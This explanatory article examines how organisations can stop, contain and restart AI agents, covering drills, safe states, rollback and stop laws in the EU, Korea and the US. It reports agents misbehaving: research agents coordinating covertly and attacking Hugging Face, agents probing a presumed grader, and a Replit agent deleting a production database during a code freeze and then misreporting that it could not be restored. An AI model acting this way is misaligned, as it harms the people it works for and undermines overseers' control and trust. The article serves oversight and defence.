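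The same logic applies when the monitor fails. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the US practices for control incidents call for policies on shutting agents down during monitor outages or tampering. Otherwise, d could be as long as the outage.

### The NCSC's advice

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. The NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* explains that, besides ending the agent's own program, organisations may need controls that quickly restrict its network access and cut its connection to the servers that run the model.

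Cutting the connection to the model stops the harness from receiving new requests, but the harness may still carry out any unfinished operations on its list. It needs to reach the bank to do so, so the same stop should also block its network access to the bank.

The NCSC also recommends that credentials have the shortest practical lifetime and that proxies supply them where possible. Giving each agent its own identity, as the NCSC recommends, lets organisations revoke one agent's access without locking out a member of staff. When organisations assess the damage an agent could do, they should consider the sessions it is already logged in to as well as its keys and passwords.

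Operators may need to repeat important constraints during long tasks in case the agent loses track of them, as happened to the Meta director, but the NCSC tells organisations not to rely on prompts alone.

Operators may want to run an agent only during office hours at first, when more people are available to intervene, and extend its work to nights and weekends after the controls have proved effective. In guidance from May 2026, the NCSC told organisations to decide who can stop an agent before they deploy it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

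The August advice is aimed mainly at organisations that give agents considerable autonomy, and formal guidance will replace it. Its list of controls is good, but "immediately" is too vague to test. The treasury department would have to replace the word with a time limit, such as five seconds from the command to the last payment the bank accepts. The plant's limit would depend on the process safety time.

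### Stopping hundreds of agents at once

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* concludes that testing agents individually can miss what they can do together. These were research agents with reduced safeguards, so the incident doesn't show how often ordinary agents would behave like this.

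Stopping the agents in such a group one at a time would be slow and unreliable. At five seconds each, stopping 1,200 agents would take 100 minutes. If each stop works 99% of the time, 12 agents on average would still be running at the end, and any of them might pass the task on to new agents. A single control that cuts off all the agents, such as a shared network gateway, avoids both problems as long as every agent depends on it.

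Stopping an agent also leaves in place what it has told other agents. According to War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, some agents set hidden tripwires to find out how a presumed grader worked and passed on the results, even though they expected this to end their own runs. Successive generations of agents found the same shared infrastructure, so messages could outlast the agents that wrote them. An operator therefore has to close or isolate shared message boards, files and task lists, or the next agents may continue from the same notes.

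Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its own systems, but it couldn't switch off the agents running at OpenAI. Perez notes that OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later. During those four days, nothing Hugging Face had done would have prevented the agents from attacking another company. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in the NIST workshop concluded that isolating a single machine may not contain an agent with access to several services, and that credential revocation needs more work.

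A hospital may well have several agents that share a task list. If staff stop the agent that orders medicines, another agent might pick up its unfinished orders. The hospital has to define the span of control for the whole group, including any agents that a supplier runs.

### Stand-down drills

A stand-down drill tests whether an agent still has access to any system, or is still doing anything, after it is told to stop. Homeland Security News Wire recommends running the drill on agents working as a team and withholding access to all systems until they pass.

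In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a drill for companies that run broadband networks. An employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes to make, including a queued message to a supplier and a queued account update, then withdraws permission halfway through. Tsipursky considers a green light on a dashboard insufficient evidence, so testers check independently that the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the sub-agents ended and the logs recorded what happened.

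For the treasury agent, testers could use 200 invented payments and a simulated bank. The agent divides the work among four sub-agents and schedules ten payments for the afternoon. After about 80 payments, the accountant presses stop. The company might set these conditions for a pass:

| What the testers check | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|
| The last new action that any service accepts | No more than five seconds after the command |
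| The agent's old credentials, which testers try to use themselves | Every service refuses them |
| The harness and the sub-agents | None is running, and none restarts within an hour |
| The scheduled payments | The system has cancelled them or is holding them for a person |
| The bank's records and the harness's log | They agree on every payment |

A single failure fails the drill, because one surviving credential may be all the agent needs. The times should come from a record that the agent can't alter. The chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga argues, in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that the US practices overlook the most useful record. They suggest monitoring the model, the harness, the host and the network, but leave out the identities and tokens through which a deployed agent acts. He has a commercial interest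 in this, but he is right that the bank's log would show a revoked token that still works, while a log of the agent's program might miss it.

A drill is a proof test of the stop, so the approximation for the cut-out applies here too. Suppose something disables the stop once every two years on average. For example, a developer connects a new service and forgets to include its credential. With λ at 0.5 a year and a drill every three months, the average probability of failure on demand is

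0.5 × 0.25 / 2 ≈ 0.063

or about one stop in 16. Weekly drills reduce it to about 0.005, or one in 208. That is frequent for a test involving people, but software can run most of it against a simulated bank overnight, and staff can take part a few times a year.

As with the pharmacist's test orders, 30 drills without a failure would support a failure rate below 10%, and running them weekly would take about seven months. The results also stay valid for longer than those from a test of the agent's judgement, because if the stop works outside the model, a new model version doesn't change how the bank handles a revoked token.

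A more capable model might, however, find a stored key or start an extra copy of itself, though its predecessor never did either. The US practices advise operators to expect agents to find misconfigurations and vulnerabilities often, according to National Law Review. The company should therefore repeat the drill after every model update, though it can keep some of the earlier results. Some drills should begin during a difficult task, when the agent has many tools available, because an idle agent is easy to stop.

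### The objection that a stop comes too late

Garrett Gross of the security company Portnox argues in SC Media that a kill switch addresses the wrong problem, because the agent has already acted by the time anyone uses it. He says that the failure in every major incident was excessive access, which organisations should have limited beforehand. Portnox sells access controls, but the nine-second deletion at PocketOS supports his objection to kill switches, since even someone watching would probably have been too late to stop it.

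Gross is right about harms that a single action can complete. The company needs a limit or an approval gate for these, and a faster stop is no substitute. ISO 13850 likewise treats the emergency stop on machinery as an addition to other safeguards.

Many failures last longer than nine seconds, though. If Knight Capital's $460 million loss had grown evenly over the 45 minutes, a complete stop after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. That would still have been a severe loss, but the firm might have survived it on its own. The Meta director could have kept most of her emails if her first message had ended the program.

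Perez's incident data suggests that organisations often lack the means to stop an agent in time. Two language models from different companies classified about 1,400 reports of harm from AI systems, and the study kept 1,213. The analysis found no stop in about 80% of those. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing was mostly technical for agents and mostly legal or institutional for economic and informational harms. These figures are rough because the language models may have misread some reports, and judging whether a stop could have worked requires speculation.

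Gross also wants organisations to revoke an agent's access automatically as soon as its behaviour moves outside policy. This automatic stop needs the same short-lived tokens, central checks and lists of credentials as a stop that a person triggers. An organisation that follows his advice on access would have most of what it needs for a fast stop, but it would still have to find out whether the stop reaches the sub-agents and the payments in the bank's queue.

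## The safe state after a stop, and the conditions for restarting

Stopping an agent, even with all its sub-agents and queued payments, leaves the patients, the vessel and the company's accounts in whatever condition the agent left them. That condition may already be dangerous or become dangerous if nobody acts. Railways have dealt with a simple version of this problem. Perez explains that on current British trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, the train keeps moving and the driver decides whether to continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely.

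### Why switching off can cause the accident

A running chemical reactor keeps heat, pressure and half-reacted material under control. Perez notes that cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause the runaway reaction or toxic release that the shutdown was supposed to prevent. Operators therefore shut a plant down in a fixed order. They might stop the supply of raw material first, keep the cooling pump running until the reaction dies down, and cut the power last because the pump depends on it.

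Many automatic safety systems are themselves fail-safe. In 2017, attackers were using malware, later named Triton, to reprogram the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant, reportedly in Saudi Arabia, when the controllers entered their failed state and shut the process down. The shutdown led investigators to the malware.

### The parked train at Lac-Mégantic

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, and left it for the night. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*, he set hand brakes on five locomotives and two cars. The railway's rules called for at least nine hand brakes, and investigators concluded that the train had needed between 17 and 26. The engineer tested the hand brakes with the locomotives' air brakes on,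 so the train didn't move and the hand brakes seemed strong enough.

The air brakes depended on a compressor in the one locomotive that was still running. After the engineer left, that locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off the breakers in the cab, as railway instructions directed, and the compressor stopped. Air then leaked out at about one pound per square inch per minute, too slowly to trigger the cars' automatic brakes. Just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in Lac-Mégantic at about 1.15, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

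The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Investigation findings in the July 2013 rail accident in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec* (2014) reports that the parked train relied on a locomotive that was not in proper working order. The train was safe only while that engine ran, and the firefighters had no reason to know this. The railway sent an employee to the scene, but he was a track foreman with no background in operating locomotives.

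A company can make the engineer's mistake when it tests what happens without an agent. Suppose it disconnects the plant agent for an hour and the vessel stays at a safe temperature. The test shows very little if a second agent was adjusting the cooling water during that hour. The company has to disconnect everything the stop would disconnect, then wait long enough for a slow change to appear.

### Choosing what happens next

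Designers have five main options when an agent stops, and they can combine them.

| Option | What happens | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last setting | Existing orders or settings stay in force | The last setting was the error, or conditions change |
| Return to a default | The system moves to a value that engineers chose in advance | The default doesn't suit this patient or this batch |
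| Hand over to a simpler controller | A well-tested program keeps the process within limits | The work needs judgement |
| Hand over to people | Staff receive the unfinished work and the records they need | There are too few staff or too little time |
| Finish the current transaction, then halt | The harness completes the step in progress and starts nothing new | The step in progress is the harmful one |

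The plant agent's operator should usually hold the last temperature target that a person approved. Holding a target rather than a valve position lets the plant's ordinary control system keep correcting the heat, and the vessel may be safe for a whole shift. If the heater stayed at its last power, a vessel at 170°C gaining 3°C a minute would reach its 200°C limit in ten minutes. The simple controller described earlier should take over if the temperature reaches that controller's boundary of 189°C, but a takeover may spoil the batch. At that rate of heating, the operator has about six minutes to prevent one.

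For the hospital agent, the best choice is to hold existing orders and pass everything else to people, since suspending all orders would stop the patients' treatment. But holding orders also preserves the agent's latest mistakes. The agent makes 600 changes in an eight-hour shift, or 75 an hour, so a fault that began two hours before the stop leaves 150 suspect changes. At three minutes each, one pharmacist would need seven and a half hours to check them. The pharmacist should first check the changes with the soonest next dose, including any dose due under an order the agent may have wrongly cancelled. Staff also need a list of orders about to expire, because a held order for an antibiotic can run out without anyone noticing.

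A stop can also fall between two related changes. Suppose the agent is switching a patient from one blood thinner to another. If it has cancelled the old drug but not yet ordered the new one, the patient gets neither, and if it ordered the new one first, the patient may get both. The harness should treat the two entries as a single transaction, so that either both take effect or neither does.

The treasury agent should finish recording any payment it has already sent and then halt. If the harness closes before the bank replies, the company doesn't know whether the supplier has the money, and a restarted agent may pay again. Waiting for the reply usually takes seconds. The harness can also give each payment a unique reference so that the bank can refuse a second payment with the same one. The harness holds all unsent payments. Most suppliers can wait until their invoices fall due, but if the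 agent also pays wages, someone must be ready to pay them manually on the usual day.

### When the agent goes silent

A stop may happen without anyone ordering it. If the harness crashes or the network fails, no command arrives to start the fallback, so the equipment has to start it when the agent's heartbeat is missing. Railways followed a similar principle in the nineteenth century. Crews of a stalled train clipped small explosive charges to the track behind it, which went off under the next train. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, quoted by Perez, a driver who heard one had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

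If the plant agent sends a heartbeat every ten seconds and the controller falls back after three are missing, the delay is at most 30 seconds, in which the vessel gains 1.5°C. Falling back after one missing heartbeat would be faster, but if the network randomly loses one message in 1,000, the controller would fall back by mistake almost nine times a day (8,640 heartbeats × 0.001). Three random losses in a row would happen about once in three centuries. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so three losses in a row would happen more often than that.

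A heartbeat from the harness proves only that the harness is running. Heartbeats would continue even if the model had stopped answering, or was taking slightly longer over each order until the queue was hours long. Similarly, the slow air leak at Lac-Mégantic never triggered the train's automatic brakes. The hospital also needs an alarm on the age of the oldest waiting order. When contact returns, the agent should stay disconnected until a person readmits it. Otherwise a faulty connection could switch control back and forth all night.

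### Undoing what the agent did

Perez lists messages, payments, orders and changed records among the effects that a halt cannot undo. Companies have three main ways to deal with these effects, two of which require preparation.

A snapshot is a copy of a system's data at one moment, which staff can restore later. A staged change is one that the agent has written but that takes effect only at a set time or when someone releases it, so staff can delete it before then. A compensating transaction is a new action that offsets an old one, such as asking a supplier to refund a wrong payment. It is the only option once an effect has left the company's systems, and it may fail or only partly work.

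Compensation also has to happen in the right order. Suppose the treasury agent changed a supplier's bank details to a fraudster's, paid an invoice and marked it as paid. If an accountant marks the invoice unpaid before correcting the bank details, the next scheduled run may send the fraudster a second payment.

In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, although he had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. Lemkin then wrote, in posts that LatestLY reproduces, that Replit had told him a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried it anyway, and "the rollback did work". The software engineer Vanlightly describes the advice as coming from the AI. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already said that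 returning to an earlier checkpoint would restore the database.

So the data was recoverable, and the agent was wrong to say otherwise. Staff should learn from documentation and practice how to restore a system, since an agent that has just made a serious error is a poor source of advice on repairing it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to Fortune (2025), the company's changes included automatically separating development databases from production ones, improving rollback and developing a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation is the most useful of these because it prevents the agent from reaching the live database and deleting it.

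Lemkin was also fortunate that the checkpoint survived. At PocketOS the agent deleted the backups along with the database. A snapshot protects against an agent only if none of the agent's credentials can delete it. A company must also keep snapshots for longer than an error can go unnoticed. If it deletes them after seven days and an accountant finds the error on day ten, every remaining snapshot contains the error.

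Replit's rollback discards everything after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits. If hospital staff restore a 9.00 snapshot at 11.00, they erase the nurses' records of the drugs given at 10.00, and a patient may receive a second dose. The hospital should instead reverse only the agent's entries, which it can find if the agent has its own identity in the log. It should still keep the snapshot in case the whole database is lost.

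### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A working agent can also stop because its model is no longer available. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. At 5.21pm Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

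The government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but describes a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal, and customers who used it through other companies' clouds waited longer. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce.

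Buying the model from another company gave no protection. Amazon's cloud service confirmed that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in every region, according to a Reuters report cited in The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*. Contracts give customers little protection either. Under Anthropic's standard terms, as quoted by Mondaq, the company can suspend a service that the law prohibits and is not liable for the customer's losses.

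Few critical systems can have depended on Fable 5, which had been public for only three days, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. The companies most at risk were those whose software automatically adopts the newest model, as National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* also notes. A similar order against a model that a hospital had used for a year would be much more disruptive.

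The restored service also differed from the original. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, so an agent could change models in the middle of a task. Users receive a notice, but a harness must be able to recognise it and decide whether to continue. A customer who had tested an agent before 12 June would need to test it again.

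### What a hospital, plant or bank would need

Security executives interviewed in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* recommend listing every process that depends on a model and avoiding reliance on one provider. A second provider is useful only if the hospital has already tested its model with the same prompts, tools and patients. Otherwise, the hospital would be switching to an agent it doesn't know during an emergency. The same government order or network failure might also affect both providers, so the hospital still needs a way to work without any model.

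An organisation probably can't do all of a stopped agent's work by hand. If the agent makes 600 changes in a shift and each takes a person four minutes, the work takes 40 hours, or a full shift for five people who do nothing else. If only a fifth of the changes are urgent, one person can make those in eight hours. Somebody therefore has to decide before an outage which work will stop, and write that into the manual procedure. The decision depends on how long the outage lasts, since work that can wait a day may not be able to wait 19 days.

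Staff also need practice working without the agent. Suppose 30 people are qualified to do this work and the hospital wants each of them to work one manual shift every three months. With five people per shift, it needs six manual shifts out of about 270, or roughly 2%. These shifts would also show whether four minutes per change is realistic and whether the written instructions still match the computer system.

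People can take over from a stopped agent only if they have records and access that don't depend on it. A hospital should copy current medication charts every hour to a system the agent has no credentials for, and be able to print them. A plant needs the approved temperature range for each product and a control panel that works without the agent. A treasury department needs a list of its suppliers, their verified bank details and the payments due, and two employees who can log in to the bank themselves. Mondaq recommends keeping backups off-site, which would also protect them from a fire or flood.

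This preparation reduces the savings the agent was supposed to bring. A company that can't afford to keep enough trained people should give the agent less of the work, or choose work that can safely stop for several weeks.

### From grounding to return: the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has the best-developed procedure for returning a system to service after a dangerous failure. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, Europe's regulator did so on 12 March, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 13 March. The FAA's order took effect immediately, before anyone had established the cause. It allowed aircraft already in the air to continue to their next planned landing, which is the "finish, then halt" option in the table.

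The problem lay in a flight-control program that could push the aircraft's nose down, and in how the program interacted with a sensor, the pilots and the certification process. Boeing changed the software, and pilots needed new training. The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, after 20 months, but each aircraft still needed the specified corrections before it could fly. Return depended on proof that the risk was gone, and Perez observes that the original order didn't set a date for it or tie it to the end of the accident investigation.

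An organisation can follow the same sequence with an agent, starting by preserving the evidence: the prompt, the model's exact name, the saved notes, the agent's permissions and the logs from both the harness and the bank. Stopping the agent and repairing the damage can each destroy some of this evidence. Perez warns that cutting the power may corrupt logs, and restoring a snapshot overwrites the damaged database. The harness should therefore send its log to another machine continuously, and staff should copy the damaged database before they repair it.

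Investigators then look for a cause, and engineers test a correction on the cases that failed as well as on ordinary work. They also have to deal with the agent's saved notes and held requests. If the notes contain a false statement about a supplier, the restarted agent may repeat the error. A held order may be for a patient who has since gone home, so the hospital should discard the queue and have the agent work from current records.

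A named person then authorises the return to service in writing. The hospital should choose this person, perhaps its chief pharmacist, and a deputy before anything goes wrong. Perez found no AI law or policy that specifies who may authorise a return to service or what evidence they need, so the organisation has to write that rule itself.

The agent should restart with less authority than it had before the stop. The treasury agent might make 20 payments a day, each below $2,000 and approved by a person. Even if the approver misses every error, the company can lose at most $40,000 a day. Ten working days without an error, or 200 payments, would show only that the error rate is probably below 1.5%, by the 3/n rule. At this stage the small caps give more protection than the clean record does, so the company should raise them slowly.

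### Where the aircraft comparison breaks down

Every 737 MAX had the same basic flaw, which engineers could locate and reproduce. The cause of an agent's harmful action may be impossible to find. Requiring an identified cause before restarting would then keep the agent off forever, while waiving that requirement would mean restarting it with the fault still present. A workable compromise is to restart the agent without the permission that made the harm possible. If nobody can explain why the treasury agent changed a supplier's bank details, it can return to paying invoices while a person makes all changes to bank details.

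A corrected aircraft also stays corrected until someone alters it, but an agent's provider can change the model or its servers a week after the agent returns to service. The authorisation to restart should therefore cover only a named configuration and lapse when that configuration changes.

Airlines lost a great deal of money during the 20-month grounding but could not end it themselves. With most agents, the organisation that loses money from the stop also decides when to restart. A finance director with 400 unpaid suppliers will be tempted to accept a weak explanation. The person who authorises the restart should therefore work outside the department waiting for the agent and be free to refuse.

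## Who must provide a stop, and who may order one

Hospitals may differ in whether they test their stop every week and appoint someone to authorise restarts. A law that binds them all has to specify who must build a way to stop the agent, who must use it, and which public authority may order its use, but few AI laws cover all three. With a factory machine, by comparison, the manufacturer fits the emergency stop, the employer trains workers to press it, and a safety inspector can order the machine out of service.

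### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires the provider to build the stop. The provider is the company that develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. Article 14(4)(e) applies to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many medical devices and credit checks. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Perez notes that the Act neither defines a safe state nor explains how a system should reach one. If a button halts the hospital agent halfway through switching a patient's blood thinner, it is unclear whether the provider has complied.

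Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be consistently accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle. A provider whose agent runs on another company's model may struggle to guarantee this. The article mentions fail-safe plans only as one possible way to make a system robust, so a provider can comply without one.

The duty to use the stop falls mainly on the deployer, the organisation that runs the system. Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend use and tell the supplier and the national authority if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. Perez points out that the provider writes those instructions and that the Act gives deployers no independent means of finding the risks. Under Article 20, a provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that it has reason to think breaks the rules.

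No public authority may press the stop button itself. National market surveillance authorities can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system, and must act themselves if the company doesn't. A recall can include disabling a system already in use, but the authority may give the company up to 15 working days to comply. An agent like the treasury agent, at 10,000 actions a day, could take 150,000 in that time. The European Commission has a similar power over the general-purpose models that agents run on. A provider that disobeys can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

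The provider's duties can also pass to someone else. A hospital that buys an agent that drafts letters and starts using it to change medication orders has changed the system's purpose and may become the provider of a high-risk system. The original supplier must then generally give the hospital information and reasonable technical access, but Perez notes that the Act intends this help for proving compliance, not for stopping the system. The duty to provide a stop can therefore fall to an organisation that is less able to build one than the supplier.

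### Which agents count as high-risk

The duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems don't apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

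The August 2028 date would apply to the hospital agent if it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess. EU device law usually requires such an assessment for software that informs or decides a patient's treatment, so an agent that changes doses would probably qualify, but one that only books porters would not.

The plant agent is harder to classify. Annex III covers AI in critical infrastructure only if it serves as a safety component in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, so an ordinary factory falls outside it. Even at a waterworks, lawyers could dispute whether an agent that writes settings is a safety component. The Act's recitals describe a safety component as something that protects the infrastructure but isn't necessary for it to function, which fits a pressure monitor better than a controller.

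The treasury agent is almost certainly not high-risk. The financial uses in Annex III are assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. An agent that pays suppliers does neither, however large the payments.

Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. A hospital agent that goes on sale in July 2028 could stay exempt until such a change. How long it stays exempt will depend largely on whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change. A separate rule applies to systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals.

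### The Machinery Regulation

The EU Machinery Regulation could affect an industrial agent sooner, because it applies from 20 January 2027, whatever the agent's risk category under the AI Act. Most machines must have an emergency stop unless it wouldn't reduce the risk. If a machine has "self-evolving" behaviour and works with some autonomy, the manufacturer must also design its controls to keep it within its defined task and range of movement, and to let people correct it at all times.

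An agent that a manufacturer supplies as part of a machine's controls clearly must meet these requirements. A factory that later connects its own agent takes on the manufacturer's duties if the connection counts as a substantial modification, which it may if it creates a new hazard that calls for extra protection. The heated vessel in the earlier examples might still fall outside the regulation, because separate EU rules govern pressure equipment.

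### Seven of forty instruments

Perez looked for stop provisions in forty AI laws, standards and company policies, including some from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding ones in seven. Perez counted a provision as binding if it let an authority order a halt, required a private party to carry one out, or required a built-in ability to halt.

| Instrument | Who must stop the system or service | Which authority may order it |
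|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The deployer or provider, if it suspects a risk or breach | National authorities and the Commission, through market restrictions and recalls |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | The developer and provider, after a serious incident | The competent state agency |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Anyone who receives an official request, unless they have good cause to refuse | The head of any central government agency, to prevent imminent harm to life or body |
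| Korea's Framework Act on AI | The operator, if ordered to end a violation | The Minister of Science and ICT, after an investigation |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | The provider, on finding illegal content | Regulators, who may suspend the service |
| China's 2026 measures on human-like AI | The provider, on finding a major security threat | Regulators, who may end the service |
| California's AI Transparency Act | A licensee that has removed the system's ability to label its output | State or local lawyers, who may ask a court for an order |

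Of the seven laws, only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean ones provide for stopping an AI system in operation. The others provide for stopping a service, a flow of content or one customer's use. Only the EU AI Act expressly requires someone to build the capacity to stop. Korea's minister can only recommend an emergency shutdown function, although a company must generally carry out a shutdown if it receives an official request. Perez doubts that the Korean power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no dedicated body supports it.

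The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide for delaying or withholding the development or release of a dangerous model, but Perez found nothing in them about stopping one that is already running.

The figure of seven in forty slightly understates what the law requires. Thirteen of the forty are similar US state laws on companion chatbots, and counting those as one would give seven in 28. Perez also left out laws that regulate an existing activity in which people now use AI, so the survey wouldn't include the EU's kill functionality rule for trading firms or the Machinery Regulation, although both require a stop. A trading firm or factory may therefore have stronger duties under its own industry's law than under any AI law.

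### What stopped the system in 1,213 incidents

Perez's study of incidents uses the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 copy held 1,480 incidents. Perez set 80 aside to develop the method and had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently classify the other 1,400. For each incident, both models read a summary and up to eight reports, then recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. AI was incidental in 187 incidents, which left 1,213.

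Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or about 80%. Perez did not count it as a stop if a company withdrew its product after the harm was complete. The other 241 incidents each ended in one of five ways.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision, such as withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or official | 58 |
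| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 |

Built-in technical stops made up only 13% of the total, but they may still be the best kind. When one works instantly, there may be no harm to report, so the incident never enters the database. For the same reason, the 80% isn't the failure rate of stops in general.

When nothing stopped the system, the models classified a stop as either available but unused, or possible but absent. For absent stops, they also classified whether the technology or the legal authority was missing. The table shows the results by how independently the system acted. Some counts were calculated from Perez's percentages and totals.

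| | Not agentic | Assists a person's decision | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 155 | 48 | 38 |
| A stop was available but unused | 190 | 103 | 47 |
| Legal authority was missing | 467 | 34 | 5 |
| Technology was missing | 71 | 25 | 30 |
| All incidents | 883 | 210 | 120 |

Across all systems, the legal authority to order a stop was missing in 506 of the 632 incidents where a stop was possible but absent. For agentic systems, however, the technology to stop them was missing in 30 of 35 such incidents. Perez therefore proposes a legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop. A duty to build a stop would not have been enough in another 47 agentic incidents, where one existed but nobody used it.

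These figures are weak evidence about the hospital, plant and treasury agents. Perez counted any system as agentic if it pursued an objective over several steps with limited supervision, which includes self-driving cars. Of the 30 agentic systems that lacked the technology to stop, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and six were software agents. Better sensors are the remedy for a car that fails to recognise a lorry in its path, but the treasury agent needs a credential that staff can revoke quickly.

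### How reliable the classifications are

Claude and Codex agreed on whether AI was central in 91% of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the share of cases in which the two agree, and E is the share expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 for the three judgements.

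On the question of what stopped the system, observed agreement (A) of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.46 imply chance agreement (E) of about 0.63. The models would have agreed nearly two-thirds of the time by chance because "no stop" was so common, which makes kappa low even though they usually agreed. For feasibility, E was only about 0.41, so real disagreement explains more of the low kappa. The models often differed over companies that could have switched off their own systems but had no legal duty to do so. One model might call that stop available and the other call it absent.

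Perez settled disagreements by personal review or by rules fixed beforehand, and resolved the remaining doubtful cases against the article's argument. The opposite choice would raise the share with no stop from 80% to about 86%. The models can also agree on a wrong answer. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases where they had agreed and changed five.

The finding that legal authority was usually missing is much less secure. One of Perez's rules automatically counted harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If those cases counted as technical instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%. Perez acknowledges that the result depends heavily on the rule. The agentic result hardly depends on it, because the agentic column had only five legal cases. However, how independently a system acted was one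 of the judgements the models agreed on least.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and other American proposals

Perez found no US AI law that lets an authority halt a running system. When the government wanted to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it used export controls. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents, including when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the report is due within 24 hours. But neither law lets the officials who receive these reports stop the model.

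In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut down the model, its training and any modified versions under their control. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

The AI Kill Switch Act would go further by letting the government order a stop. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The bill went to the subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. Neither it nor the other federal proposals, including the Stop Rogue AI Act and the AI Emergency Button Act, had become law by early October, when Perez wrote that Congress had created no regime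 for stopping AI.

According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would apply to companies that operate an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and earn at least $500 million a year from it. They would have to be able to block accounts, disable particular capabilities, reduce the system's computing power or shut it down completely. After a serious incident, the secretary of homeland security could order any of these measures in proportion to the danger. The company would carry out the order, preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it had complied.

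One trigger is unintended conduct by an AI system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage. Other triggers, such as a system sabotaging a shutdown command or ignoring instructions in critical infrastructure, don't require as much harm. If the hospital agent wrongly ordered a fatal dose for two patients, the death threshold wouldn't be met, but a stop order might still be possible if the agent had also ignored an instruction to stop.

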